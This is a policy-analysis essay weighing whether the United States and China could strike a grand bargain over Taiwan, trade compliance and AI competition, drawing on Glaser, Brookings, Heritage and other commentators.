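In *A U.S.-China Grand Bargain*, the political scientist Charles Glaser proposed that the United States end its commitment to defend Taiwan. In return, China would settle its maritime disputes peacefully and accept a long-term American military presence in East Asia. More recently, Wu of Fudan University argued in *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* that Trump and Xi could reset the relationship.

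In a critique of Glaser's plan, Pacific Forum (2019), a research institute in Honolulu, argues that the plan can work only if Beijing never wants anything beyond Taiwan. It also argues that controlling the island would extend Chinese air cover and make it easier for Chinese submarines to reach American aircraft carriers. If so, the concession would make China stronger. This is a serious problem for a grand bargain, because the United States could not reverse the concession if China continued to arm. It would have made its main concession at the start in return for a promise that China would have to keep for decades.

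The two governments may also want incompatible things. According to Brookings' *Trump, Xi, and the false hope of a grand bargain*, Beijing would expect Washington to accept Chinese control of Taiwan and an uncontested Chinese sphere of influence in Asia, while Washington would expect Beijing to renounce force against Taiwan and change its economic policies. If neither would give way on Taiwan, no exchange on AI or trade could resolve the conflict between these demands. Legarda and Gunter (2026), in *Xi seeks to buy time as he meets Trump in Beijing*, considered a grand bargain highly unlikely and saw a choice between a marginal deal and none.

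China Books Review's *Keep it simple* argues that a limited bargain would be easier to achieve and better for American interests. It notes that China fell well short of its purchase commitments under the 2020 trade deal. The record since Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 is better where compliance is easy to see. The Heritage Foundation's *The Trump–Xi Summit* reports that China suspended certain rules as promised and seemed to be on track with its soybean purchases. China did less about the chemicals used to make fentanyl, and some of its measures resembled ones it had taken and reversed in 2024.

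This supports separate deals with terms that outsiders can check. But Beijing gives up little by buying soybeans, so the record is weak evidence of whether it would keep a promise that was easy to check but required it to give up a lot. Small deals can build useful habits without preparing either government for a much harder choice.

Sankey (2026), in *Trump Should Be More Ambitious With China*, argues that trade deals are not enough to sustain the relationship. This objection is stronger when the United States is gaining in AI while China gains in economic weight, since no soybean purchase would reassure Beijing about how Washington might use its AI lead at its peak. Without settling their other disputes, the two governments could sign a separate agreement not to sabotage each other's AI projects or nuclear command systems, lasting well past the expected peak. Each would benefit from it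 when the other was stronger. However, cyberattacks are hard to trace, so this promise would be much harder to check than a soybean purchase.
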